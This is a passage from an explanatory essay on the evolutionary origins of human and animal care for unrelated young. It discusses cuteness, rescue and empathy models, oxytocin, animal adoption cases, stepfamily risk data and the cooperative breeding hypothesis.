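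The researchers had registered their predictions in advance, so they could not choose hypotheses to fit the results. But a toy panda differs from a pillow in much more than its proportions, including having a face. The large difference in ratings therefore supports the baby schema less directly than Glocker's altered photographs do. Ratings of how infantile and how beautiful the objects were followed a similar pattern, so the experiment may have measured general appeal as well as cuteness.

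A strong baby schema seems to be only one way of being cute. In a marketing experiment reported in *Cuteness conquest* (2026), participants rated whimsical designs lower for baby schema than babyish designs (4.35 compared with 4.94) but at least as cute overall (6.03 compared with 5.78). They rated both sets cuter than a control set (4.58).

### Does cuteness prompt care or play?

Much of the evidence that cuteness leads to care comes from people saying how much they would like to take care of an infant in a photograph, which does not require them to provide any care. The psychologists Gary Sherman and Jonathan Haidt argued in 2011 that cuteness prompts people to engage socially with an infant, for example by playing with it, rather than to care for it. On this view, care may follow once people are involved with the child.

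Observations of mothers give this some support. Kawaguchi and Waller describe a study in which mothers of more attractive infants were more affectionate and playful with them, while mothers of less attractive infants tended to give more routine care. If cuteness directly prompted caregiving, the attractive infants should also have received more feeding and changing. The men in Glocker's experiment rated the enhanced infants as cuter than the unaltered ones but did not want to look after them more, although different men gave the two kinds of rating. In two other experiments, people played a game of pretend surgery more carefully after seeing pictures of baby animals than after seeing pictures of adult animals. These results are harder to interpret because being careful with one's hands is useful both for feeding an infant and for playing with one.

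The age at which babies are cutest can also help show why cuteness evolved. If it evolved to direct care towards need, it should be greatest at birth, since a newborn can do less for itself than a baby of eight months and, by one estimate, about a quarter of infants in much of human history died before their first birthday. Cuteness should peak later, when the baby can smile back and play, if it evolved to encourage social engagement.

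*The impact of facial abnormalities and their spatial position* cites a finding that cuteness ratings rise between 3 and 11 months of age, which favours Sherman and Haidt. Puppies, similarly, are most attractive to people at about the age of weaning. But *In the mind of the beholder* cites three studies in which younger infants received higher ratings. The findings may conflict partly because the studies compared different ages, since *Eye Size Affects Cuteness in Different Facial Expressions and Ages* reports that children become less cute as they grow older. A peak late in the first year would fit both an earlier rise and a later decline. It would fit poorly with the suggestion in *Female and male responses to cuteness, age and emotion in infant faces* (2010) that women's sensitivity to cuteness evolved to direct care to their youngest child.

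Cuteness could still play a role in care even if it peaks well after birth. A mother who has just given birth has a strong cue in the newborn beside her and may not need a cute face to motivate her. Other adults lack that cue, and their help may become more important as the baby spends more time away from its mother. Similarly, puppies can benefit from a human carer once they no longer depend on their mother's milk.

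Young that look healthier also tend to seem cuter. Golle and colleagues asked most of the same volunteers how often each infant or puppy was likely to be ill, and those that looked sicklier received lower cuteness ratings. Facial abnormalities also lowered ratings, even when researchers added them to pictures of the same infants. If cuteness directed help to whoever needed it most, sicklier infants should look cuter. In terms of Hamilton's rule, however, a healthy infant may need less from its parent (a smaller *c*) and be more likely to survive and have children (a larger *b*). Selection could therefore favour stronger attraction to healthy infants, so the sickest would attract less tenderness despite needing more help.

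### How much of the response do people learn?

Lieberman and colleagues' argument for built-in cues to kinship does not apply to infancy, because people can see who is an infant but not who is kin. A small child sees adults feed, carry and smile at babies, who have large heads and round cheeks, and could learn to associate those features with affection. The child could also learn this from dolls and cartoons.

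Children of preschool age largely agree with adults about which faces are cute, but by then they have had several years to learn. Results from infants conflict. Glocker and colleagues cite evidence of a response to baby schema at four months, whereas Kawaguchi and Waller describe a study in which infants of three and a half and six months looked longer at adults than at other infants. The preference for pictures of infants over adults appeared by ages 7 to 10 in one study, but in another only at 13 or 14 in girls and two years later in boys. A late start does not prove that people learn the preference, because unlearned traits such as beards can also appear late.

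*Creation and Validation of the Japanese Cute Infant Face (JCIF) Dataset* reports that parents were better than non-parents at telling which of two versions of a Japanese infant's face was cuter. Experience with a baby could sharpen this ability, but people who notice cuteness more might also be more likely to have children. Similar results in Japan and the United States don't settle the role of experience either, because children in both countries grow up with stuffed animals and large-eyed cartoon characters. A better test would compare people who had seen few such toys and cartoons and had little contact with infants. For now, an inherited bias that experience strengthens fits the evidence at least as well as Lorenz's fixed instinct.

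### What the cue account predicts

If people care for unrelated beings because of those beings' infantile features, they should care more when the features are stronger. Knowing that a child is someone else's, or that an animal belongs to another species, should make no difference when the features are equally strong. A plain baby could receive less tenderness than a very cute puppy. Care should also weaken as a child grows up and its face lengthens, unless some other cue or motive sustains it.

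The altered photographs support the prediction of a graded response, at least for ratings. The evidence that people ignore group and species is weaker. Golle and colleagues found that cuteness influenced white volunteers' gifts of toys less when the infants were African than when they were white, and Kawaguchi and Waller report that how readily infant faces capture attention also varies with race and species. None of these experiments compared a relative's child with an equally cute stranger's child.

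This account fits the adopted baby more easily than the other puzzling cases of care without return. The disabled son may still need his mother's care at fifty, but by then he has the face of a middle-aged man, unless his condition has left him with childlike features. If the same parental mechanism produces her care for him, it must also respond to something other than looking like a baby, such as helplessness or distress.

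## From seeing need to giving care

In a model published in 2013, the psychologist Stephanie Preston proposed that people who rush to save a stranger are using a mechanism that mammals evolved to rescue their own young. Helplessness and distress are central to her model, and her main example is a rodent mother fetching a stray pup.

### Pup retrieval in rats

Newborn rats are blind and hairless and cannot keep themselves warm for long. A pup that ends up outside the nest makes calls too high for people to hear, and its mother picks it up in her mouth and carries it back. In *How Did Altruism Evolve?*, a Quanta Magazine interview, Preston describes rodents doing this repeatedly for hours. When experimenters gave mothers a choice between a chamber with a pup and one with cocaine, the mothers chose the pup. This drive can fade with time.

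Female rats that have never been pregnant usually avoid pups at first. In 1967 the psychologist Jay Rosenblatt kept such females with young pups day after day. Within about a week, most were licking the pups, crouching over them and carrying them to a nest. Males did the same, and so did females whose ovaries or pituitary gland he had removed. The behaviour therefore does not require the hormones of pregnancy, although a mother that has just given birth responds much sooner.

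The delay seems to come from a conflict between avoiding pups and approaching them. In an inexperienced rat, the unfamiliar smell of pups activates the amygdala, a region involved in both fear and approach. The amygdala then activates circuits for withdrawal. Approach depends on the medial preoptic area, at the front of the hypothalamus. This area acts on the dopamine pathway to the striatum, a region involved in pursuing rewards. Mothers with damage to the preoptic area stop retrieving their pups. Virgins that cannot smell, or that have damage to part of the amygdala, start retrieving sooner than usual.

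In a new mother, hormones make the preoptic area more responsive and weaken her avoidance of pups. A virgin female lacks these hormonal changes, but over several days the pups' smell becomes familiar and her avoidance fades, until her tendency to approach is strong enough to produce care. Nothing in this process depends on relatedness, so a female can come to care for unrelated pups. Wild rats probably had little need to check for relatedness, since a female that spent days beside a litter was usually its mother or a relative.

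Some mammals are more selective. A ewe learns the smell of her own lamb within hours of giving birth and then drives other lambs away. Lambs can walk almost immediately and mix with the rest of the flock, so a ewe that accepted any lamb would often feed those of other ewes. People respond warmly to infants they have never met, which makes them more like rats than sheep in this respect.

### When people come to the rescue

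Preston thinks people have inherited the same opposition between approach and avoidance. In her model, an observer is most likely to help when the victim is vulnerable, the need is immediate, and they know how to give the aid. A bond or familiarity with the victim also makes help more likely. If a person who cannot swim sees someone fall into a fast river, the amygdala activates avoidance. If the observer feels safe and expects to reach the victim in time, it promotes approach instead. The brain can make these predictions about movement, strength and timing quickly, without conscious deliberation.

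Her best-known example is Wesley Autrey, who was on a New York subway platform with his two young daughters when a young man having a seizure fell onto the tracks. A train was coming and there was no time to lift the man out, so Autrey jumped down, pressed him flat between the rails and lay on top of him while the train passed about a centimetre above them. The man was plainly helpless and would have died without immediate help. Autrey had worked in tight spaces, on submarines and in construction, which may have helped him judge that they would fit. By Hamilton's rule it was a terrible decision, since he risked leaving his two daughters fatherless to save someone unrelated to him.

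The case illustrates the model but does not test it. Everyone on the platform could see that the man was helpless and that the train was close, but only Autrey jumped. Preston can explain this by supposing that the others did not expect to succeed, but nobody measured their expectations beforehand. Without that measurement, the model is consistent with both jumping and staying put.

Experiments on donations provide a more controlled test of immediacy. *The Benefits and Costs of Empathy in Moral Decision Making* (2025) describes a study in which Kogut and Ritov asked people how much they would give towards a drug that could save either one child or eight. People offered the same amount in both cases. When the researchers added a name, age and photograph, donations for the single child rose dramatically. This fits a mechanism that responds to a particular victim rather than to the number of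 lives. It does not show that the mechanism is parental, however, because any theory in which vivid suffering moves people would also predict this result.

### Nurturance and protection in people without children

In 2018 the psychologist Mark Schaller proposed something broader, a *parental care motivational system*. This set of mechanisms responds to children and childlike things, produces tenderness and regulates behaviour. The idea goes back to William McDougall, who in 1908 traced all tender emotion to a parental instinct. Schaller reasoned that because human children take so long to mature, selection must have favoured ways of keeping them alive as well as producing them. He expected every normally developing person to have this system, including those who never become parents.

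Rosenblatt's rats show that a caring response can exist before parenthood, and questionnaires suggest the same for humans. Schaller, Buckels and other colleagues developed the Parental Care and Tenderness questionnaire, in which people report their own responses. Parents generally score higher than non-parents and women higher than men, but scores vary widely within each group. The questionnaire has separate scales for *nurturance*, the inclination to tend and comfort, and *protection*, the inclination to keep a child safe from threats.

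Protectiveness can make people less kind to outsiders. Gilead and Liberman asked 450 Americans, most of them without children, about their attitudes to Arab Americans. Thinking about caregiving increased prejudice when the researchers had presented Arab Americans, rather than a natural disaster, as a threat. Hofer and colleagues asked 410 adults to judge the same kind of wrongdoing by an adult or a child. People with high protection scores judged the adults more harshly, while people with high nurturance scores were more forgiving towards the children.

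The system may also compete with the motivation to find sexual partners. Beall and Schaller showed 92 non-parents pictures of either abandoned kittens and puppies or abandoned furniture. Those who saw the animals reported less interest in short-term sexual relationships. Conversely, people who had imagined an erotic encounter with a stranger felt less tenderness towards cute infants than people who had imagined a walk through a suburb. Biologists would expect such a conflict because time and energy spent on finding mates can't be spent on raising young.

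These side effects are useful evidence because a mechanism for guarding children might increase prejudice, whereas a general wish to be kind would not be expected to. But the studies mostly used brief reminders and ratings, and their interpretation can be circular. For example, Beall and Schaller used kittens to activate the parental system, which already assumes that tenderness towards kittens is parental. Pictures of abandoned animals may also make people sad, and sadness alone could reduce their interest in sex.

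Schaller left open whether nurturance and protection belong to one system or two. Protection may have developed from mechanisms for self-defense, and nurturance from the relationship between parent and child. If so, an experiment that shows only increased caution provides little evidence about the origins of tenderness.

### Batson's generalised parental nurturance

The social psychologist Daniel Batson offered an account in which understanding other minds has a larger role. Batson (2010), in *The Naked Emperor*, questioned whether kin selection, reciprocity or group selection could explain why people want others to be well for their own sake. He proposed instead that this desire comes from *generalised parental nurturance*, which depends on four evolutionary developments:

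1. Mammals evolved parental nurturance.
2. Humans, and possibly a few other species, became able to see others as beings with feelings and intentions, and so to recognise even subtle needs.
3. Tender, empathic emotions became an important part of parental nurturance in humans.
4. Humans developed cognitive capacities that allow them to extend these emotions, and the altruism they produce, beyond their offspring.

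Suppose a friend says calmly that she has lost her job. A mechanism that responded only to crying or a babyish appearance would not respond to her, but someone who understands what the job meant to her can recognise her need and feel the tenderness that a parent feels for a child in trouble. Batson (2009) argued in *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* that such concern arises when a person perceives another's need and values the other's welfare for its own sake.

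Batson's fourth step makes "misfire" a less natural word for human care for strangers than for a warbler feeding a cuckoo. In Preston's model, a helpless stranger can set off an old response much as a cuckoo's call sets off feeding. In Batson's account, people can extend care while knowing, as an adoptive mother does, that the recipient is not their biological child. Their tenderness may still be a side effect of parental care.

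In the discussion of Batson's essay, the primatologist Frans de Waal agreed that parental care was a plausible origin but objected that it could not be the whole explanation. He argued that evolutionary theorists would still have to show what survival advantage people gained by using the mechanism for unrelated adults. Batson replied that his account required only that selection against the wider response was not strong. He added that shared childcare among early humans could have been a step towards concern for non-relatives. If Batson is right, extending care to strangers need not have benefited the carer, although shared childcare may have done.

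Batson did not attribute all helping to this mechanism. In a 2009 discussion on the National Humanities Center website, he accepted that much helping by children and non-human primates is probably not based on empathy. A toddler who picks up something an adult has dropped may simply enjoy joining in.

### Does similarity matter more than vulnerability?

A rival explanation is that people care about others by modelling them on themselves. Watching a needle prick someone else's finger activates parts of the anterior cingulate cortex and anterior insula that are also active when the observer is in pain. De Waal and Preston developed a theory of empathy along these lines in 2002. Sharing another's distress gives the observer a reason to relieve it, and should be easier when the other person is similar or familiar. But Preston thinks people also often respond to urgent need without first sharing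 the victim's feelings.

Studies of other animals provide some evidence for the rival account. De Waal cites a finding that mice become more sensitive to pain after watching a cage mate in pain, but not after watching a stranger. *The Benefits and Costs of Empathy in Moral Decision Making* describes rats that freed trapped cage mates even when doing so gained them no social contact. An anti-anxiety drug stopped them from helping, so the rescuers probably needed to feel some distress themselves.

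Robert Cialdini and colleagues argued in 1997 that people help those in whom they see something of themselves. They found that empathic concern no longer predicted willingness to help once they controlled for how much participants felt they overlapped with the other person. If concern depends on similarity or overlap, a student should feel more for another student than for an injured dog.

Batson, Lishner, Cook and Sawyer tested this in 2005, and Batson reports the results in his 2009 essay. Undergraduate women read an article, supposedly a pilot for a new newspaper feature, about Kayla, who had badly broken her leg, and a volunteer who was helping her with rehabilitation exercises. The versions of the article differed only in whether Kayla was a 20-year-old student, a three-year-old child, a five-year-old dog or a four-month-old puppy. The women rated how similar Kayla was to themselves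 and how much concern they felt for her, on a scale from 1 to 7.

As expected, the women considered the student, who was about their own age and at their own university, most similar to themselves, and the two animals much less similar. But they felt less concern for the student (4.25 on average) than for the child (5.42), the adult dog (5.22) or the puppy (4.84). This is a serious problem for the view that concern depends mainly on perceived similarity.

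The experiment is weaker evidence that the women's concern came from parental care. Unlike a child or dog, a student with a broken leg can ring her friends and understand that she will recover. The women may have thought that she needed less help, or that adults have a special duty to children and pets. They also only reported their feelings about a story and did not have to look after anyone.

The ratings for the two animals also fit poorly with an explanation based on infantile features. If those features produced the concern, the puppy should have received at least as much as the adult dog, but it received 0.38 points less, though that difference may be due to chance. Batson interpreted the women as responding to anything resembling offspring, whether a child or a pet. But an adult dog resembles offspring mainly in being dependent on people, so dependence may explain the results better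 than a babyish appearance.

Later experiments kept the victims' species and age group the same and varied their faces. According to McDowell's thesis, Lishner and colleagues found in 2008 that people felt more empathic concern for a person in need shown with an infant-like face than for one shown with a mature face. Lishner then helped to repeat the work, but Blankenship, Bullock and colleagues (2021), in *Failure to Replicate the Infant-like Characteristics Effect on Empathic Concern*, reported three online experiments that found little evidence of the effect. The participants had no contact with a researcher, which may have made a difference, but a response that depends on a researcher being present would not be a strong basis for explaining care between strangers.

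Facial features may still influence how people treat adults outside the laboratory. *The Benefits and Costs of Empathy in Moral Decision Making* cites an analysis by Johnson and King of 1,200 men convicted of serious crimes in the Minneapolis area. Baby-faced men were less likely to go to prison, even after the researchers accounted for other features of their cases. Judges may have felt protective towards these men, but people also tend to see baby-faced adults as honest and naive, so judges may instead have thought them less dangerous.

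Similarity also has effects that the Kayla experiment does not rule out. People show weaker brain responses to the pain of people from other ethnic groups and supporters of rival teams. These results do not clearly favour the self-modelling explanation over a kinship explanation, because relatives tend to resemble each other in appearance, attitudes and personality. People who feel more concern for those similar to them might be responding to similarity as a cue to relatedness.

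A weaker pain response to outsiders may be better evidence about shared distress than about concern. In an experiment by Ashar and colleagues, volunteers in a brain scanner listened to true stories of illness, homelessness and other hardship. Concern was associated with activity in the striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, regions involved in reward and value, while distress was associated with activity in the insula and the somatosensory cortex. The effect of similarity can also reverse. In one study, vegetarians and vegans had stronger brain responses to pictures of suffering animals than to pictures of suffering people.

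Modelling another person accurately is not enough to produce care. A chess player imagines an opponent's position to defeat her, and people in competitive games may feel pleasure at an opponent's disappointment. Care does not seem to require sharing a feeling either. Batson gives the example of an unconscious accident victim, for whom people feel concern although the victim feels nothing for them to share. Someone who favours the rival explanation could reply that observers imagine how they would feel if they woke up injured, but the observers would still need some reason to care about the victim instead of merely feeling relieved that it had not happened to them.

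The two explanations may describe different parts of the same response. Modelling can help a person work out what is wrong, especially when the need is hard to see, while nurturance makes them want to help. A better experiment would vary similarity and vulnerability separately, for example by describing students who have much or little in common with the participants and who can or cannot manage their injuries alone. On the present evidence, vulnerability can outweigh a large difference in similarity, but the experiments do not show that the response to vulnerability evolved for raising children.

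### The evidence from oxytocin

Some researchers have looked for a chemical link between parenthood and wider kindness. The hormone *oxytocin* acts on the womb during labour, helps release milk and also affects the brain. Prairie voles, small rodents that live in pairs and raise their young together, groom cage mates that have been through something stressful. *The Benefits and Costs of Empathy in Moral Decision Making* reports that this consoling behaviour stopped when Burkett and colleagues blocked oxytocin receptors in the anterior cingulate cortex. This suggests that a hormone involved in birth and nursing also contributes to care between adults. But the voles consoled only animals they knew, so the finding does not directly support an explanation of kindness to strangers.

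Oxytocin may not be essential to care for young. In 2023 Berendzen and colleagues bred prairie voles without working oxytocin receptors, and these voles still bonded with their mates and raised pups to weaning. Other mechanisms may have compensated for the missing receptors during development, which would explain why blocking the receptors in normal adults has a larger effect. Either way, the finding suggests that oxytocin is one of several influences on care.

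The human evidence is mixed. Mothers and fathers have higher oxytocin levels when they respond to their infants, but contact with a baby might raise oxytocin as well as result from it. In 2005 Kosfeld and colleagues found that men who inhaled oxytocin entrusted more money to strangers in a laboratory game. Declerck and colleagues repeated the experiment with a larger sample in 2020 and found no overall increase in trust. The game is also a poor test of care for those who cannot reciprocate, because the partner may return a profit.

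### From rats to people, and from minutes to years

Similar brain regions are active when rodents care for pups and when people help strangers. Activity in the human reward circuit predicts how much people will give to orphans they have seen in photographs, and part of this circuit is active even when a researcher makes people pay a tax to a food bank. Preston takes this overlap as evidence of a shared mechanism. But as she points out, the striatum responds to many rewards, including cocaine. Its activity during a donation shows that giving can be rewarding, but that activity would be much the same if people had learned to enjoy giving because others praised them.

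The rodent experiments are stronger evidence about causes than human studies, because researchers can damage a brain region or block a receptor in a rodent and see whether care stops, which they cannot do to healthy people. The behaviours are also very different. A rat carries a pup a short distance in response to its smell and calls, while a person may arrange surgery for someone whose pain she learned about in a letter. The older circuits might motivate both, but no experiment has shown that link.

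Long-term care is a further difficulty for the model. Autrey's rescue was over in moments, and much of the model's appeal is that it explains such sudden urges well. The mother of a profoundly disabled man may have to wash and feed him on days when there is no emergency and no distress to prompt her. Repeated exposure can even weaken a response to suffering. According to Quanta Magazine's interview, anaesthetists, who routinely use needles, respond less than other people when they watch someone receive an injection.

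Experience can also make care easier to sustain. Preston notes that fathers respond more strongly to a baby's cries than men without children, although fatherhood may also appeal more to men who were already responsive. She argues that once people have learned what to do, they no longer have to rely on instinct each time. Rosenblatt's virgin rats may therefore offer a closer parallel to long-term care than the subway rescue does, since days of living with the pups changed how they behaved. The parallel is still limited, because a rat cares for her pups only for the few weeks until they can feed themselves, while the disabled man's mother has cared for him for fifty years.

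## Unrelated infants

An adopter takes on all of a parent's work, often for years, and some other animals adopt as well as humans. Gorrell, McAdam and colleagues (2010), in *Adopting kin enhances inclusive fitness in asocial red squirrels*, cite reports of adoption in at least 62 species of mammal. Most of these species live in groups of relatives, where a female that takes in an orphan is probably helping kin. She may also benefit from belonging to a larger group, so it is hard to tell why the behaviour persists.

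### Squirrels that adopt relatives

Red squirrels avoid this problem because they live alone and chase each other off their territories. Over 19 years in the Yukon, researchers followed 2,230 litters and found five adoptions. Every adopter was related to the orphan, with a relatedness (*r*) of at least one eighth. Each orphan had between two and four nursing females close by, only one of them a relative, so the chance of all five going to relatives at random was about 1%. In another 29 litters, the mother died and a nursing female lived nearby, but nobody adopted. Only two of those litters had a relative within range.

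Gorrell and colleagues then estimated both sides of Hamilton's rule. Pups in larger litters are less likely to survive until spring, so *c* was the extra risk to the adopter's own pups, weighted by her relatedness to them, and *b* was the orphan's chance of surviving in its new litter. In all five adoptions, *rb* was greater than *c*. The two relatives that did not adopt already had three pups each, and adopting an orphan would have meant a net loss for them.

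The fit is only approximate. In two of the adoptions the estimated gain was 0.0002 of a surviving pup, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Two other adopters had lost their own litters, so they had no pups to put at risk. By the study's estimates, these two would have gained more by adopting two orphans each, but each adopted only one.

The squirrels also seem to be selective only when they take pups into the nest. In earlier experiments, researchers moved pups between nests, and the foster pups grew as fast as the mother's own. Gorrell and colleagues suspect that a female recognises which neighbours are her relatives and judges an orphan by who its mother was. If so, a female can follow Hamilton's rule when she chooses an orphan, even though she ignores relatedness when she nurses.

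### Kangaroos that adopt by mistake

King, Forsyth and colleagues (2015), in *Adoption in Eastern Grey Kangaroos*, found 11 adoptions among 326 young, a rate more than ten times that of the squirrels. The adopters were not closely related to the young they took in. Four of the adoptions were the result of two pairs of mothers swapping offspring. At least three other mothers lost their own young after adopting, and one of them kicked her own away when it tried to follow her.

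The researchers think these mothers adopted by mistake. A kangaroo usually sniffs a youngster before letting it into her pouch, but if something frightens the group she may flee with whichever one climbs in. The youngster then takes on her smell. Nobody saw this happen, but adoptions were more common in years when many mothers had large young in the pouch, as one would expect if they were mix-ups. No female adopted any of the twelve older young that lost their mothers during the study, and most females were aggressive towards them, so the adoptive mothers were not responding to the needs of orphans.

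### Chimpanzees and bonobos

Chimpanzees fit neither pattern well. *Altruism in Forest Chimpanzees* (Boesch, Bolé and colleagues, 2010) reports on 36 young in the Taï forest of Ivory Coast that survived at least two months after losing their mothers. Other chimpanzees adopted 18 of them, which meant waiting for the orphan during travel, protecting it in conflicts and sharing food with it for two months or more. Males made ten of the adoptions, although they normally do little for their own offspring. The researchers could test relatedness for four of the orphans that adult males adopted. One was its adopter's own offspring, and the other three were unrelated to their adopters. Orphans with a close relative in the group were no more likely to be adopted.

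Some of the males put a lot of effort into caring for infants. Fredy spent two hours cracking 196 nuts and shared pieces of 79% of them with Victor, an unrelated infant. Porthos carried an unrelated female infant for 17 months, even during dangerous encounters with neighbouring groups. Ulysse ended two adoptions after his rivals began to harass the orphans. Adopted orphans were no more likely than other orphans to survive for two years, but deaths were so common in these groups that a real benefit could have gone undetected.

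A male orphan might become his adopter's ally, but Boesch and colleagues point out that this cannot explain the adoption of females. A simple response to infant cues does not explain the pattern either, because adults at Taï do not usually wait for other mothers' infants or react when those infants whimper at being left behind. Something besides the whimper must matter, such as the mother's absence or an earlier friendship between her and the adopter, which may have existed in three of the adoptions by females. Local conditions may also matter. *‘Adoption’ by Maternal Siblings in Wild Chimpanzees* reports that adopters at sites in East Africa have been older siblings, a grandmother, and females that were infertile or had not yet given birth.

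*Two wild female bonobos adopted infants from a different social group* (Tokuyama, Toda and colleagues, 2021) describes two females, Marie and Chio, who each took in an infant from outside her own group. Marie already had two dependent daughters when she adopted Flora, who was about two and a half. Marie carried, nursed and fed Flora, and her own elder daughter screamed when Marie refused to carry her as well. Chio, who was in her fifties and probably past breeding, adopted a three-year-old called Ruby. Both infants were still alive at the last report, after 18 and 12 months. DNA inherited through the female line showed that neither infant was related to her adopter on the mother's side, though they could still have been related through males.

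Neither female needed practice at mothering. The infants might later have become allies, but Tokuyama and colleagues also suggest that bonobos are simply very attracted to infants. Chio had once carried a dead monkey of another species for more than a month. Such attraction does not always help the infant. *A lethal incident during an intergroup encounter in bonobos* describes a female that obtained an infant from another group after a violent encounter, while its mother was still alive. She cared for it for a day and kept carrying it after it died.

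Marie groomed her own daughters more often than Flora. Of the 96 times observers recorded her grooming one of the three young, 53 involved her elder daughter, 30 her younger daughter and 13 Flora. She could evidently tell her own young from Flora and preferred them, but she still looked after all three.

### The capuchins that raised a marmoset

*Cross-Genus Adoption of a Marmoset (Callithrix jacchus) by Wild Capuchin Monkeys* (Izar, Verderane et al., 2006) describes an adoption that neither kinship nor a future alliance could plausibly explain. In March 2004, an infant marmoset no more than two months old appeared in a group of capuchins in Brazil, clinging to an adult female. She carried it until July, around the time she became pregnant, and a second female then took over. Adult marmosets weigh about a tenth as much as capuchins, and the juvenile capuchins adjusted their play to the infant's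 size. During a week of systematic observation, the marmoset received about as much maternal care as a capuchin of the same age. It disappeared after 14 months, when it was almost an adult.

The primatologist Dario Maestripieri proposed in 2001 that adoption of unrelated infants is a harmful consequence of the mechanisms that bond primate mothers to their young. Izar and colleagues thought the capuchins' care for the marmoset showed the nurturing tendency he described. But people fed this group every day as part of a tourism project. The extra food may have made the capuchins less sensitive to the energy they spent on the marmoset. It probably also helped the marmoset survive, since the marmoset foraged much less than the young capuchin. Nobody knows how the marmoset came to be in the group, and the researchers drew "no strong conclusions" from a single case.

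Later observations of other capuchins are another reason for caution. Max Planck Society's *Capuchin monkeys caught abducting baby howlers* reports that camera traps recorded four howler monkey infants being carried, nearly always by the same young male capuchin. The researchers first thought of adoption, but a male cannot nurse an infant, and they came to regard these cases as abductions.

### Who adopts among humans?

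In many human societies, children are adopted mainly by relatives. Families in the Pacific islands adopt each other's children very often, and in 1976 the anthropologist Marshall Sahlins used this as evidence that human kinship does not follow biological relatedness. In *Adoption and Kinship in Oceania* (1980), Joan Silk found that most adopters there were close biological relatives of the child, such as grandparents, aunts and uncles. Children tended to move from large families to relatives who had few children or none.

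Hamilton's rule would predict this pattern, since a childless aunt gives up little by raising a niece or nephew. But the pattern could also arise without an evolved preference for kin, because relatives often live nearby and share land, and parents may trust them more.

Modern adoption through agencies is different, because the adopters may never have met the child's family and may live on another continent. Many adopters cannot have children of their own, which lowers *c*, as it did for the squirrels that had lost their litters. Even so, care for an unrelated child fails Hamilton's rule. Tokuyama and colleagues write that empathy or a strong desire to raise a child often motivates human adoption, and they class such adoptions as byproducts of other adaptations. Silk's pattern has not disappeared, since relatives and step-parents still account for many modern adoptions.

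### What stepchildren show about parental care

In Canadian records from 1974 to 1990, stepfathers beat young children to death at a much higher rate than fathers did, which suggests that parental care is not a simple response to infantile features and helplessness. If it were, a man should feel much the same about his partner's baby as about his own. The psychologists Martin Daly and Margo Wilson estimated from these records that fathers beat to death about 2.6 of every million children under five who lived with them each year. For stepfathers the figure was about 322 per million, more than a hundred times as high.

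Daly and Wilson argued that parental love makes people tolerate a baby's crying and demands, and that step-parents on average feel less of this love. They did not claim that humans evolved to kill stepchildren. Even at the higher figure, about 3,100 young children lived with a stepfather in any one year for each one killed in this way. Homicide is therefore weak evidence of how most stepfathers behave, although it may be the extreme end of a more widespread difference in tolerance.

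Researchers have disputed the size of the difference. In 2000 Hans Temrin and colleagues reported that Swedish stepchildren faced no greater risk of homicide by a parent. Daly and Wilson replied that stepchildren are older on average, whereas most victims are very young, and that comparing children of the same age showed a higher risk in Sweden too. In 2019 Gavin Nobes and colleagues repeated the British part of the research with newer data. They found that the risk to young stepchildren was about 16 times as high as the risk to genetic children. The figure fell to about six times when they adjusted for the fathers' ages, because young men are more violent and stepfathers of small children tend to be young. Nobes and colleagues found no extra risk to stepchildren over four.

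A sixfold difference is still large, but poverty, a history of violence or conflict with the mother could account for part of it. Adoptive families help separate these factors from relatedness. A Dutch study by Marinus van IJzendoorn and colleagues (2009) found more maltreatment in stepfamilies but not in adoptive families. In the United States, Laura Hamilton, Simon Cheng and Brian Powell (2007) found that, after adjusting for income and education, adoptive couples invested as much in their children as biological parents did.

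Agencies screen adoptive parents, who have usually wanted a child for years, so they are a poor test of how an average adult would treat a stranger's baby. But they do show that low relatedness need not reduce care. The evidence from stepfamilies suggests that parents care more for some children than others, and the evidence from adoptive families suggests that the difference depends on something other than knowing who is kin. One possibility is commitment to the child from the start, which a stepfather may lack if he wanted only the mother.

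### Were humans selected to care for other people's babies?

The anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy has proposed the strongest alternative to the side-effect explanation. According to her *cooperative breeding hypothesis*, our ancestors could not have raised such slow-growing children unless others helped the mother carry and feed them. Selection would then have favoured adults who responded readily to other people's babies, and babies who were good at engaging adults. Natural History's *Meet the Alloparents* argues that human empathy grew out of shared care, and that such care came before large brains.

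The hypothesis starts from a difference in childcare between humans and other apes. *The Role of Ontogeny in the Evolution of Human Cooperation* reports that in other living apes mothers provide almost all childcare, whereas in humans other people provide about half of it after early infancy. Among the Efe, foragers in central Africa, a baby has 14 caretakers on average and by 18 weeks spends more time with them than with its mother, as Natural History also reports. According to *The emergence of emotionally modern humans*, only humans and one group of South American monkeys, the marmosets and tamarins, combine parental care with extensive feeding of the young by others.

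Most Efe caretakers are close kin, so kin selection could have started the process. Helpers might also have received help with their own children in return, or been allowed to stay in the group. Forager camps also include in-laws and unrelated families, and someone who helped only with related babies would have been a less useful neighbour. In other cooperative breeders, unrelated animals that join a group often help as much as relatives do.

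Burkart, Allon and colleagues (2014), in *The evolutionary origin of human hyper-cooperation*, tested whether shared care goes with a general readiness to help. They gave 24 groups from 15 primate species the same task. A bowl of food stood on a sliding board outside the cage. An animal could bring the board closer by pulling a handle, but it could not reach the bowl while holding the handle, and the board slid back when it let go. An animal that pulled could therefore only feed others. To rule out play, the researchers also ran sessions with an empty bowl and counted only animals that pulled more often when there was food. In groups that kept providing food, they then blocked access to the bowl to see whether the animals would pull less when nobody could eat.

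The amount of care that a species' young receive from individuals other than the mother predicted the species' helpfulness better than brain size, social tolerance, cooperative hunting or strong bonds between adults. The next best predictor, bonds between mates, scored 16 points worse on a scale for comparing explanations, where a gap of ten is usually decisive. The researchers first fitted a line relating care to helpfulness in the other primates, then added 21 kindergarten children from Zürich, who fell close to it.

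### Objections to the hypothesis

The animals in this experiment gave food to familiar group members, many of them relatives, so the results concern helpfulness in general, not care for strangers' infants. Burkart and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one test and that a comparison of 15 species has limited statistical power. Three of the most relevant species, the marmoset and two tamarins, belong to one family, although the analysis accounted for shared ancestry. The children may also have learned to share at home or in kindergarten.

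Results from other studies are more mixed. Horn, Bugnyar and colleagues (2020), in *Sex-specific effects of cooperative breeding and colonial nesting on prosociality in corvids*, note that cotton-top tamarins and meerkats, which both breed cooperatively, have shown no helpfulness in some experiments. Burkart (2015), in *Opposite effects of male and female helpers on social tolerance*, studied 49 marmosets and found that groups with more female helpers were less helpful overall. Thornton, McAuliffe and colleagues (2016), in *Fundamental problems with the cooperative breeding hypothesis*, see neither good reason nor clear evidence to think that shared care leads to larger brains or better social understanding. Their criticism concerns intelligence, so the cooperative breeding hypothesis could still be right about tenderness.

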